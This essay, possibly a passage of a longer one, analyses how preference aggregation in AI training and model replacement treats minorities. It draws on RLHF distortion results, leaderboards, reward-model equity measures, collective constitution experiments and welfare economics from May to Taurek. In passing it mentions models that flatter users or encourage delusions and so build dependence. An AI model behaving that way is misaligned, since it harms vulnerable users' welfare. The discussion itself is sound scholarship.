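The exponential case can favour a tiny minority over everyone else. Suppose β is 5 and 3% of users value option *b* at 1 and options *a* and *c* at 0. The other 97% value *c* at 1, *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0. Nearly all the recorded comparisons involve *c*, but the starting model almost never produces *c*, so training can only shift the model between *a* and *b*. Against *c*, *b* wins 3.6% of the time and *a* wins 3.2%. So *b* gets the higher score and training moves the model towards *b*, although *a*'s average utility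 is more than six times as high.

These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how often standard training goes badly wrong. They also assume that the Bradley-Terry formula describes each individual's preferences, and they treat each prompt separately, ignoring what a model learns about one question from answers to another.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to RLHF. It traces the exponential result to the mismatch in the example, where people compared replies that the starting model hardly ever gives. The paper analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a representative case, the distortion of this version is roughly proportional to β × *B*, where *B* is a bound on how far the source of the compared replies differs from the starting model, measured as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If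 the two match, the distortion is proportional to β, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor.

The two papers' theorems are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open, but the papers draw different conclusions about RLHF. Gölz and colleagues stress that Nash learning keeps its guarantee however the company samples its comparisons, while *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* presents its results as theoretical support for RLHF, with only moderate losses unless the mismatch is extreme. A model change could easily create a mismatch, for instance if a company trained its new model on comparisons of the old model's replies.

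Public leaderboards pool choices in the same way. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare replies from two anonymous models, and the site has ranked models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a lower-ranked model could be about β times as useful on average as the winner. A company that cites a leaderboard rank to justify a new model has the same problem as one that relies on its own pooled ratings.

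Even a distortion of 1, which means that average welfare is as high as possible, wouldn't protect a minority. In the first row of the running example, the average rises while 100 people lose 5 points each. Halpern and colleagues give a simpler case, in which one reply is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half of the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, so maximising the average gives no reason to prefer the first reply. The maximal lottery has a better guarantee for the average than Borda, but it can be worse for a minority. Among the 100 users who ranked three models, it always picks A, which forty of them like least, while Borda picks the compromise.

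A company that cared about the distribution of preferences would need different data. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population produces the same results as one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under fairly mild assumptions, if the company records which choices came from the same person. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

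### What averaging does to a smaller group

Pooling can reduce a minority's influence even when nobody makes mistakes. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a proposal for how self-driving cars should decide in unavoidable accidents. The Moral Machine project had asked millions of people whom such a car should spare. Other researchers suggested describing each person's answers by a list of weights, such as how much the victims' ages matter, then averaging the lists and having the car follow the average.

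The model has two groups, a majority and a minority that makes up a share α of the population. Everyone in a group has the same weights, which form an arrow pointing in some direction. If the angle between the two groups' arrows is φ, they disagree about a share φ ÷ 180° of randomly drawn dilemmas. The averaged arrow lies between them, closer to the majority's. Simple geometry then gives the share of disputed dilemmas that the minority wins:

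(1 ÷ φ) × arctan[α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)]

A minority of 10% wins 9.7% of the dilemmas the two groups disagree about when the angle between their preferences is 30°, 7.0% at 90° and 2.3% at 150°. The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most. At 150° they disagree about five dilemmas in six, and nearly all of those are decided against the minority.

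Feffer and colleagues then let the groups misreport their weights. If the minority exaggerates, the majority can always exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average equals the majority's true weights, because its reports count for more than half of the average. Sometimes the groups would keep adjusting their reports forever, but whenever they reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

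The strategic result probably matters less for chatbots than the loss of influence under honest averaging, which happens without any coordination. The strategic result treats each group as a single player that knows what the other will report, but the millions of people pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't coordinate like that.

One alternative is a *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. A 10% minority would then win 10% of disputes on average, and nobody could gain by lying about their preferences. But it ignores how much people care, so a large majority with a faint preference would nearly always beat a few people with a great deal at stake.

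### How well one reward model fits different people

Researchers can check whether a reward model predicts some people's choices better than others'. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, borrow measures that economists use for income inequality. If *E*ᵤ is the model's error or accuracy for user *u*, *Ē* is the average and *n* is the number of users, the *Gini coefficient* is:

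*G* = Σ |*E*ᵤ − *E*ᵥ| ÷ (2*n*²*Ē*)

The sum covers all pairs of users *u* and *v*. The coefficient is 0 if the model serves everyone equally well and approaches 1 as inequality becomes extreme. The paper also uses the gap between the best- and worst-served users and the *Kuznets ratio*, which divides the total for the top fifth of users by the total for the bottom fifth.

PickScore is a public model that predicts which of two computer-generated images a person will prefer. In a test on users who were in its training data and had more than 20 test choices each, it was right 65.4% of the time on average. Its accuracy differed by 92 percentage points between the users it predicted best and worst, so for at least one user it was right at most 8% of the time. That user nearly always preferred the image with the lower score, and training an image generator on such scores would push it away from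 what that user likes.

Chance explains part of the spread. With about 20 choices per user, the model's measured accuracy would typically vary by around 11 points between users even if it were equally accurate for everyone, but it actually varied by 18.5. By most of the measures, PickScore's accuracy was also more equal across these users than that of the study's baseline, a version of OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP. The baseline was right only 51.3% of the time, and its Kuznets ratio was 3.5, compared with 2.4 for PickScore.

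Gowaikar and colleagues got less encouraging results with 1,000 people who had very different tastes and had all rated the same 100 jokes. As training went on, the average error fell while the Gini coefficient and the largest individual error rose. A different way of rescaling people's ratings cut the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10, but the average squared error rose from 0.27 to 0.89 and the gap between the best- and worst-served users nearly tripled. The rescaled errors may not be strictly comparable, but a company that reported only the Gini coefficient could call this an improvement even though the model had become worse for most people.

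Many companies couldn't run these checks on the data they have. Several of the best-known public preference datasets don't record which person made which choice.

### Protecting the minority within the rule

A training method can also give the worst-served group priority. *Maximin* training picks the model π that maximises:

min over groups *g* of *R*_g(π)

*R*_g(π) is the average score that a reward model fitted only to group *g* gives π's replies. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this for language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which sorts raters into groups by their choices.

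Maximin, applied to welfare, would reject all four changes in the running example, because everyone starts at 20 and somebody always ends up lower. It would reject even the last change, in which 600 people lose 1 point and 400 gain 5. But if the 100 losers in the first row had started at 40, the lowest level would rise from 20 to 21 and maximin would approve that change.

Maximin also requires someone to choose a zero point for each group's scores, because pairwise choices don't determine one. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would leave every prediction the same but could change which group counts as worst off.

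Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set zero at the welfare a person would get if the model chose between replies at random. They then maximise total welfare subject to a floor for each person:

maximise Σ *w*ₙ*U*ₙ, subject to *U*ₙ ≥ *b*ₙ for every person *n*

*U*ₙ is person *n*'s welfare, *w*ₙ their weight and *b*ₙ their floor. The solution also maximises an ordinary weighted total that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. Setting everyone's floor at the highest level they can all reach together gives maximin.

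The researchers tried this on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Maximising total welfare, standard RLHF and a random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random choice would. Floors removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. The researchers calculated these results without building a new chatbot or having users try one. They inferred each person's welfare from their past choices and assumed that 15 features of a reply captured what people cared about.

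For a model change, the obvious floor for each user is their welfare under the old model. No user would then end up worse off, to the extent that the welfare estimates were right. The old model would meet every floor, so a solution would always exist if the training method could reproduce that model. But the company would need to know how each user's welfare depended on the model's replies, and it can't learn that from pooled, anonymous choices.

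### Asking the public about principles

Some companies have asked people which principles a model should follow. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody still has to combine conflicting views about those principles.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried a method that gives smaller groups some protection. About 1,000 Americans proposed short rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, an experiment that Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The software sorted participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns and found two. It then ranked each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

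GAC(*s*) = *P*₁(agree with *s*) × *P*₂(agree with *s*) × …

Suppose one group has 900 members and another has 100. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, 83% of all participants agree, but the statement's group-aware consensus is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 60% of each group supports has less overall support but ranks higher, because its consensus is 0.36. Group size doesn't affect the score, and a statement that one group unanimously rejects scores close to zero.

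This protects only people whose votes form a recognisable cluster. With two clusters among 1,000 people, a group of ten with an unusual need would be counted as part of one of them. Votes to agree or disagree also don't record how much a rule matters to someone. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles and found it about as capable as a comparison model, with less social bias. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the smaller opinion group was happier with the model.

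For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four replies to each one. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

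OpenAI used the survey to look for shared preferences. Where participants disagreed with the rules, researchers and a reasoning model proposed changes, which went to internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It acknowledged that disagreements among participants reveal cultural divides that no single default can resolve, and left them for future research. The process had no rule, such as group-aware consensus, to stop a large group from outvoting a small one.

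An average agreement of 80% could therefore hide a very unhappy minority. The average is 80% if everyone agrees with the rules 80% of the time, but also if 900 people agree 86% of the time and the other 100 agree only 26% of the time. The survey also required participants to read English, which excluded many of the people whose views might differ most. OpenAI published the participants' responses, so other researchers can look for such a minority.

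## Arguments for letting the majority or the total benefit decide

The best-known defences of the majority and satisfaction criteria are two theorems from the 1950s, one about majority voting and the other about adding up people's welfare. Both start from premises that look hard to reject, so a critic who dislikes the result for the minority has to explain which premise is wrong.

### May's case for the majority

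May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options. Each person prefers one option, prefers the other or is indifferent, and a rule turns their answers into a win for one option or a tie. May set four conditions for the rule:

- *Decisive:* every possible combination of answers gives exactly one result.
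- *Egalitarian:* if two people swap answers, the result stays the same.
- *Neutral:* if everyone reverses their preference, the result reverses too.
- *Positively responsive:* if an option is tied or winning and someone moves towards it, it wins.

He proved that simple majority voting is the only rule that meets all four. Suppose 500 users prefer the new model, 500 prefer the old, and a rule makes the new model win. By neutrality, the old model must win if everyone changes sides. But there would still be 500 people on each side, and under an egalitarian rule only the numbers matter, so the result can't change. To avoid this contradiction, the rule must declare a tie. If one person then moves towards the new model, it wins by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as its support grows.

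*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) gives examples of rules that each fail one condition. Counting one person's vote twice isn't egalitarian, and requiring a two-thirds majority for one option isn't neutral. The proof covers only two options. With three or more, several other voting methods also meet May's conditions, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out. A company that picks one new model from a dozen candidates therefore can't use the theorem to defend that choice.

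Majority voting is morally appealing because it gives every user the same power, and nobody has to convince the company that their reasons are good. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano acknowledges that the outcome can still be unequal, since some people get what they want and others don't. But the procedure is equal because the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote.

### Should the old model have an advantage?

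Under May's neutrality condition, the old model gets no advantage from being the one people already use. People have come to rely on it, but many of them would now rely on the other model if the company had released the two in the opposite order.

A defender of neutrality can reply that users who rely on the old model can vote to keep it, so their reliance already counts. But each of them gets only one vote, even if the change would destroy months of work.

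Another reason to protect reliance doesn't depend on how people vote. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, argued that people do many useful things only because they expect others to keep promises. If everyone could break a promise whenever that did slightly more good, people would stop relying on promises and lose those benefits. Likewise, if a company tells developers that a version will stay available for a year and withdraws it early for a small average gain, developers have less reason to build on the next version. This is a reason to keep the old model only to the extent that the company encouraged people to rely on it.

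Giving the old model an advantage also has drawbacks. If a change needs two-thirds support, just over a third of users can keep everyone else on a model that serves them worse. According to the encyclopedia article *Majority Rule*, Rousseau wanted more than a bare majority for important political decisions unless they were urgent. His exception would fit the decision to replace a model that is encouraging delusions, because a company shouldn't have to keep running that model while it looks for a larger majority.

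### Votes ignore how much people stand to lose

In the first three rows of the running example, the 900 people who gain outvote the 100 who lose, however large the losses, because majority voting counts a mild preference the same as a strong one.

Defenders of majority rule can argue that votes are easy to count, while strength of feeling is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate. Following the majority might also be sensible for a company that knows nothing about the size of the gains and losses, because if they are all the same size, the larger group has the larger total. But this doesn't help a company whose own tests show that a few people lose far more than the others gain. Defenders can also argue that people who lose from one change will gain from a later one, but this works only if the same people don't keep losing.

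Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) point out in *Democracy and Proportionality* that a minority with high stakes can win an ordinary vote if enough of the majority don't vote. In the third row, if all 100 losers voted, they would win as long as fewer than 100 of the 900 gainers (about 11%) did. A company that infers preferences from everyone's behaviour in an A/B test removes this accidental protection.

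### Harsanyi's case for the total

Earlier utilitarians mostly took it for granted that welfare should be added up. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the addition from two premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate them in terms of what is good for people:

- *Expected utility:* the value of a gamble, for one person or overall, is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.
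- *Pareto:* if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

To see where the addition comes from, suppose a company can give an improvement to Ann, to Bob, to both or to neither. It could toss a coin to choose between both and neither, or toss a coin to choose between Ann and Bob. Each of them has a 50% chance of the improvement either way, so the two coin tosses are equally good for each of them. By the Pareto premise, they are equally good overall. With *V* for overall value, the expected utility premise then gives:

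½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither) = ½*V*(Ann only) + ½*V*(Bob only)

If the value of "neither" is zero, the value of helping both is the value of helping Ann plus the value of helping Bob. In general, Harsanyi's theorem is that overall value *W* is a weighted sum of the utilities *U*ᵢ of all *n* people:

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ

If everyone deserves equal treatment, the weights are equal, and maximising the sum is the same as maximising the average.

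Some critics accept the Pareto premise when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. One reason is that the first coin toss always leaves Ann and Bob equal and the second never does, which may matter even though each person's chances are the same in both.

Harsanyi also had a simpler argument. If you had to choose between two societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in either, your choice would be impartial because you couldn't favour yourself. If you were also rational, you would choose the society with the higher average utility. In the first row of the example, you would have a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 5. That is an expected gain of 0.4, so you would accept the change. You would also accept the fourth change and reject the third.

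### Sums ignore who bears the loss

Someone who loses a gamble at least had a chance of winning. If the new model is worse for 100 users because it handles their dialect badly, they never had a chance of being among the 900 who benefit. The company has taken 500 points of welfare from them and given 900 points to other people.

Harsanyi could answer that the thought experiment is a way of setting self-interest aside and doesn't require anyone to actually be ignorant of their position. It also counts the losers' welfare as much as anyone else's. A company that refused to weigh gains against losses would have to let one user's small loss block a large gain for hundreds. This is a good argument for weighing them, but it leaves open whether a point lost should count the same as a point gained.

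The economist Amartya Sen showed that the theorem doesn't settle this either. "Utility" in the theorem is a number that represents how good gambles are for a person, and it need not rise in step with welfare. Suppose it is the square root of welfare, so that each extra point adds less than the one before. In the second row, 900 people go from 20 to 21 and 100 go from 20 to 8 points lower, at 12:

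- *Total gain in utility:* 900 × (√21 − √20) = 99.4
- *Total loss in utility:* 100 × (√20 − √12) = 100.8

An impartial chooser with this attitude to risk would reject the change, even though it raises mean welfare by 0.1. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports the satisfaction criterion only if we also assume that a 50–50 gamble between welfare levels of 0 and 40 is exactly as good for a person as 20 for certain. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome, who did much to popularise the theorem, considers this assumption implausible at first sight, though they think an indirect argument might support it. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for putting the worst off first, which Harsanyi considered irrational.

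### Comparing one user's gain with another's loss

Adding up welfare also requires a common unit. A one-point loss for Bob has to be the same amount of welfare as a one-point gain for Ann, and a step from 2 to 3 has to be worth as much as a step from 4 to 5.

Gambles can help measure the gaps between options on one person's utility scale. If Ann is indifferent between keeping the old model and taking a 50–50 chance of a better or a worse one, the old model is halfway between the other two on her scale. But we can't tell from her answers how large a unit on her scale is compared with one on Bob's.

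According to Harsanyi, we compare different people's welfare by imagining being the other person, with their tastes, education and circumstances. We assume that once we have allowed for such differences, people react to the same situation in much the same way. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but Harsanyi pointed out that we rely on something similar when we believe that other people have feelings at all. We also have to compare people's welfare in everyday life, for instance when a family has one nut left at the end of a trip and must decide who needs it most. Ng also defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as a unit. On that approach, though, a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same improvement.

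The steps on a five-point satisfaction scale need not be equal in size or mean the same thing to different people. Ann may give five stars to anything that works, while Bob never gives more than three. If each takes off a star, Ann may be slightly annoyed and Bob unable to do his job. Even if everyone uses the scale the same way, unequal steps can reverse the result. Suppose everyone rates the old model 3, then 60% rate the new one 4 and 40% rate it 2. The mean rises by 0.2, but if falling from 3 to 2 is twice as bad as rising from 3 to 4 is good, total welfare falls.

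The rating scale also limits how large a loss users can report. Suppose all 1,000 users start at four stars, then 900 go up to five and the other 100 drop to one. The mean rises by 0.6, and it would rise by the same amount if the 100 had lost ten times as much welfare, because no rating is lower than one star. The mean would fall only if the losers made up more than a quarter of users. Mean ratings are meant to capture the size of a loss, but in this case they would do so little better than a vote.

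The economist John Hicks had a similar worry about adding up satisfaction. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), he compared it to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

A decision-maker can avoid comparing people's welfare by approving only *Pareto improvements*, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. None of the four changes in the example qualifies, because each leaves some users worse off. Leaving the 100 users on the old model and moving only the other 900 to the new one would qualify. Hardly any large reform meets this standard, so economists looked for a weaker one.

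Economists used the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws as a test case, because it opened the country to cheaper foreign grain but hurt landlords. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod said that the public's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counted as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor thought this comparison unnecessary, because it was enough that the winners could more than compensate the losers. John Hicks developed the idea into what economists call the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, which doesn't require the winners to pay anything.

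If a point of welfare is worth $1 to everyone, the test gives the same results as the satisfaction criterion. In the first row, the 900 winners could pay the losers $500 and still be $400 ahead. In the third, they would need to pay $1,200 but gain only $900. But the test measures gains and losses in money, and people with less money usually accept less for the same loss. Suppose each winner in the third row would pay $2 for the new model, and each of the 100 poorer losers would accept $15 in compensation. The winners would be willing to pay $1,800 in total and the losers would accept $1,500, so the change would pass even though total welfare falls by 300 points.

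The test also has logical flaws. Glick and Lozada note that economists outside the field of law and economics have long recognised them. In one famous case, which Tibor Scitovsky described in 1941, a change and its reversal both pass the test.

The simpler, moral objection is that the 100 losers in the first row still end up at 15, and they don't benefit from compensation that somebody could have paid but didn't. Hicks himself wrote that economic progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims". He still didn't think losers should always be compensated, because he saw this as a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict. He also took seriously the view that people should expect some losses, such as those caused by new inventions. Someone who built a business on a free chatbot might reasonably have expected it to change, but a patient had no similar warning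 that their hospital would replace its risk model.

A defender can say that the test shows only whether a change produces enough benefit to compensate the losers, and that who should receive the benefit is a separate question. That is a reasonable use of the test, but then passing it can't justify leaving the losers uncompensated. Hicks advised economists to consider each reform together with a way of compensating the losers, and to include the cost of doing so. In the second row, at $1 a point, the winners gain $900 and the losers need $800. If arranging the payment costs more than $100, the change produces a net loss.

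### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey try to answer the objection about intensity without giving up voting. They propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects their interests. Feeling strongly about a decision doesn't by itself give someone a stake in it.

They argue that equal respect supports this better than it supports equal votes. Equal votes are fair when everyone has about the same amount at stake, as in a national election, but when stakes are very unequal, they let people who barely care control the people most affected.

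They also prove a result that connects voting with welfare. Let each person's vote count in proportion to the difference between the two options for that person's interests. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger total always wins. The weights can also favour people at lower levels of welfare, for example if they use differences in the square root of welfare. The table shows the votes for and against each change:

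| Change | One vote each | Weighted by welfare | Weighted by square root of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 5 | 900–100 | 900–500 | 99–60 |
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 8 | 900–100 | 900–800 | 99–101 |
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 12 | 900–100 | 900–1,200 | 99–164 |
| 400 gain 5, 600 lose 1 | 400–600 | 2,000–600 | 211–68 |

A company that can calculate these weights may still need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they prefer. For example, a company may know that a change of model matters a great deal to blind users who depend on it to describe their surroundings, but not know which version they prefer.

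Unlike an ordinary user survey, such a vote on a model change would have to exclude users the change doesn't affect and include affected people who aren't users, such as patients. Someone else would have to vote for people who can't judge their own interests, such as young children. The company would also have to set new weights for each pair of models, since a user might care a lot about losing the old model but hardly at all about which of two replacements she gets.

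The weights could be approximate, but a large enough error would change the result. In the third row, the 100 people left worse off outvote the others if each of their votes counts for more than nine ordinary votes. A company that estimated their stakes at ten times everyone else's would reach the right result, but one that estimated five times would not.

Even imprecise information about stakes can help. Without further assumptions, the winner of a vote can fall short of the best available option in total welfare by any amount, but Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, prove limits on this shortfall when votes are weighted by stakes. Philosophers who favour weighting disagree about the weights. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious objections and defend a different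 one.

For a chatbot company, the hardest problem may be users who vote against their own interests. If votes were weighted by hours of use, people who had become dependent on a flattering model would get the most votes and might use them to keep it. Weighting votes by stakes gives such mistaken votes more influence. It also requires comparing people's interests, so it still needs a common unit.

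### Preferences about other people

Suppose a company is considering a new model that refuses to act as a romantic companion. Of its 1,000 users, 300 use the old model this way and want to keep it. Another 600 have never used the feature but disapprove of other people using it, and 100 don't care. In a vote, the new model wins by 600 to 300, although nobody who voted for it benefits from it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would not have counted the 600 votes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished *personal preferences*, about what I do or get, from *external preferences*, about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he argued that people's right to equal consideration and respect requires us to ignore external preferences, partly because including them leads to double counting. If Ann wants a feature for herself and five friends want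 her to have it, her interest counts six times, while the interest of a user with the same need but no friends counts only once.

Ignoring every external preference seems too strict, however, because some are generous. A user might prefer a less flattering model because she worries about people with delusions. Harsanyi excluded only antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept people voting partly for the common good, since that adds support to the better options. But people who disapprove of AI companions may also believe they are voting for the common good.

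A better approach is to treat such a preference as evidence. If the worried user is right, the new model benefits people with delusions, whose welfare should already be counted. Her concern is a reason to find out whether they are at risk, but it doesn't need to be counted separately. The 600 disapproving users may also have evidence that AI companions harm people. The company should check that evidence, but disapproval alone shouldn't decide what the other 300 can have.

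Companies can't apply this distinction to most of the data they collect, because neither a thumbs-up nor a return visit shows the reason behind it. In a survey, they can at least ask "Which model works better for you?" instead of "Which model should we offer?"

### Does a company owe users what a state owes citizens?

May's and Christiano's arguments are about groups making decisions together, but a company's users are customers who didn't elect its managers and can usually leave. A state can fine or imprison people who disobey it, so it needs a much stronger justification for its decisions than a streaming service needs for changing its recommendations. A company's owners and staff also have interests, and few people think a company must run an unprofitable model forever because some customers like it.

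Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that leaving can be a legitimate way to influence a decision, as when consumers choose between products in a well-functioning market. But they think leaving can replace a say in the decision only in large, anonymous groups where the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in complicated ways. A cancelled subscription shows that a customer is unhappy, but not that the new model stopped working with her screen reader.

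Leaving can also be hard. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call it naive to defend authoritarian management by saying that workers can quit, because workers usually lose a lot by quitting. Some users are in a similar position. A developer may have to rewrite software, and people who were attached to GPT-4o couldn't get it from another company when OpenAI withdrew it. An emergency patient can't choose which risk model the hospital uses. If the hospital is public, the state's duties apply directly.

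The threat of leaving also doesn't protect a small group very well, because cancellations, like votes, reflect how many people object and not how much each person lost. A company will probably notice if 100 of its 1,000 customers cancel, but probably not if seven of 10,000 do, however badly the change hurt them.

The differences between a company and a state also weaken the company's appeal to the majority. Citizens who lose a vote have reason to accept the result because they knew about the vote, could argue their side beforehand and can try to reverse the decision later. Users lack these reasons, and those in an A/B test often don't know that a decision is being made. If a company says it owes users no democratic rights because it is only selling a product, it can't also claim democratic authority for a change because most of them preferred it.

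## Arguments for giving more weight to those who lose

Majority voting and adding up satisfaction both give a loss no more weight than a gain of the same size, but many philosophers think at least some losses should count for more. Some want to protect the people who have least, and others the people who stand to lose most, even if they are well off.

### Priority for people who have least

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they would have in it. He thought they would secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then permit inequalities only "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). In Harsanyi's similar thought experiment, people have an equal chance of being anyone, which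 favours the highest average welfare. Rawls's people don't know the odds, so they follow maximin, which means making the worst position as good as possible.

Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, and philosophers disagree about whether these include private companies. Some count only institutions that can legally coerce people, while others consider how profoundly an institution affects their lives. Rawls's least advantaged are the people with the worst prospects in life, who may not be the users a model serves worst. For example, a rich lawyer with an unusual accent may get worse transcripts from a speech recognition model than anyone else. Most of Rawls's argument for maximin therefore doesn't apply when a company uses the rule for its users' welfare.

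In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) describes a more moderate position, the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He uses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but the city is better under maximin because the worse-off child does better there. On the Priority View, the one point the disabled child would gain in the city matters more than any one of the five points the healthy child would gain in the suburb, but the parent still has to judge whether it outweighs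 all five.

The view concerns people's absolute levels of welfare, not how they compare with others. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

The Priority View doesn't say how much extra weight to give. One precise version is the *Nash product*, which multiplies everyone's welfare levels together. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, place it in a family of rules that differ only in a number α, which sets how much priority worse-off people get. A standard way to write the family is:

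*W* = Σ *U*ᵢ^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α)

If α is 0, the rule ranks options by the ordinary sum of welfare. If α is ½, it ranks them by the sum of the square roots of welfare. As α approaches 1, it ranks options as the Nash product does, so a small gain for someone with a welfare of 10 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone with a welfare of 20. As α grows without limit, the rule becomes maximin.

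The table applies four rules to the running example, where everyone starts at 20.

| Change | Majority | Mean | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 5 | Allows | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 8 | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| 900 gain 1, 100 lose 12 | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| 400 gain 5, 600 lose 1 | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Forbids |

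To check the result for the loss of 8, divide the users into 100 groups of ten, each with nine winners and one loser. Each winner goes from 20 to 21, a factor of 1.05, and each loser goes from 20 to 12, a factor of 0.6. The product for each group therefore changes by a factor of:

1.05⁹ × 0.6 = 1.551 × 0.6 = 0.931

This is less than 1, so the product falls. The factor is 1.163 with a loss of 5 and 0.620 with a loss of 12. The product falls if each of the 100 loses more than about 7.1 points, while the mean falls only if each loses more than 9.

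The threshold of 7.1 depends on setting α at 1. The loss of 8 passes if α is below about 0.45, and the loss of 5 passes if α is below about 3.4. The product also depends on where the welfare scale puts zero. If everyone started at 100 and the gains and losses stayed the same, the change with the loss of 8 would multiply the product by 1.01⁹ × 0.92 = 1.006, so the change would pass. If a single user fell to zero, the product would be zero, however much everyone else gained.

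### Worse off but not worst off

If the 100 losers start at 40 and fall to 35, they no longer end up worst off, and all four rules allow the change. The losers might be developers who spent a year fitting their software to the old model. Although they still have enough, they can complain that the company took 5 points from each of them to give other people 1 point each.

A rule against making anyone worse off, or against increasing any group's errors, can block a change that helps the people who have least. A company that promises to protect vulnerable users should therefore say whether it means those who have least or those who would lose most.

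The Priority View can't explain the developers' complaint. It gives their losses less weight than other people's because they are better off, and it treats someone who has fallen to 35 the same as someone who has always been at 35. To explain the complaint, we have to compare what each person stands to gain or lose.

### Comparing people one at a time

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin, to give each of the six an even chance. If someone told him that five deaths were worse than one, he would ask for whom they were worse, since nobody suffers more than one death. He took the same view of smaller harms, such as minor headaches, which don't add up to a migraine for anyone, however many people have them.

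If Taurek is right, neither 900 votes nor 900 points can justify the change. But his view gives the losers only limited support. He claimed that we should compare people's losses one by one, not that we ought to spare whoever would suffer most. He also thought the drug's owner could give it to a friend and let the five strangers die, and a company might likewise say that it can use its own model as it likes.

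Taurek treated shared resources differently. In his example, a Coast Guard captain must choose between rescuing many people at the north end of a volcanic island and a few at the south end. Taurek suggested the captain could justify going north if the islanders who paid for the ship would have agreed to that policy beforehand. If none of them knew where they would be in an eruption, saving the larger number would give each of them the best chance of being rescued.

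This justification fails if most of the islanders live permanently in the north. The southerners would then pay as much as anyone for a ship that would leave them behind, so they might hold out for a lower payment or some other benefit. Many model changes are similar. A subscriber with a rare accent pays the same as everyone else and may know in advance whether a change will leave her worse off.

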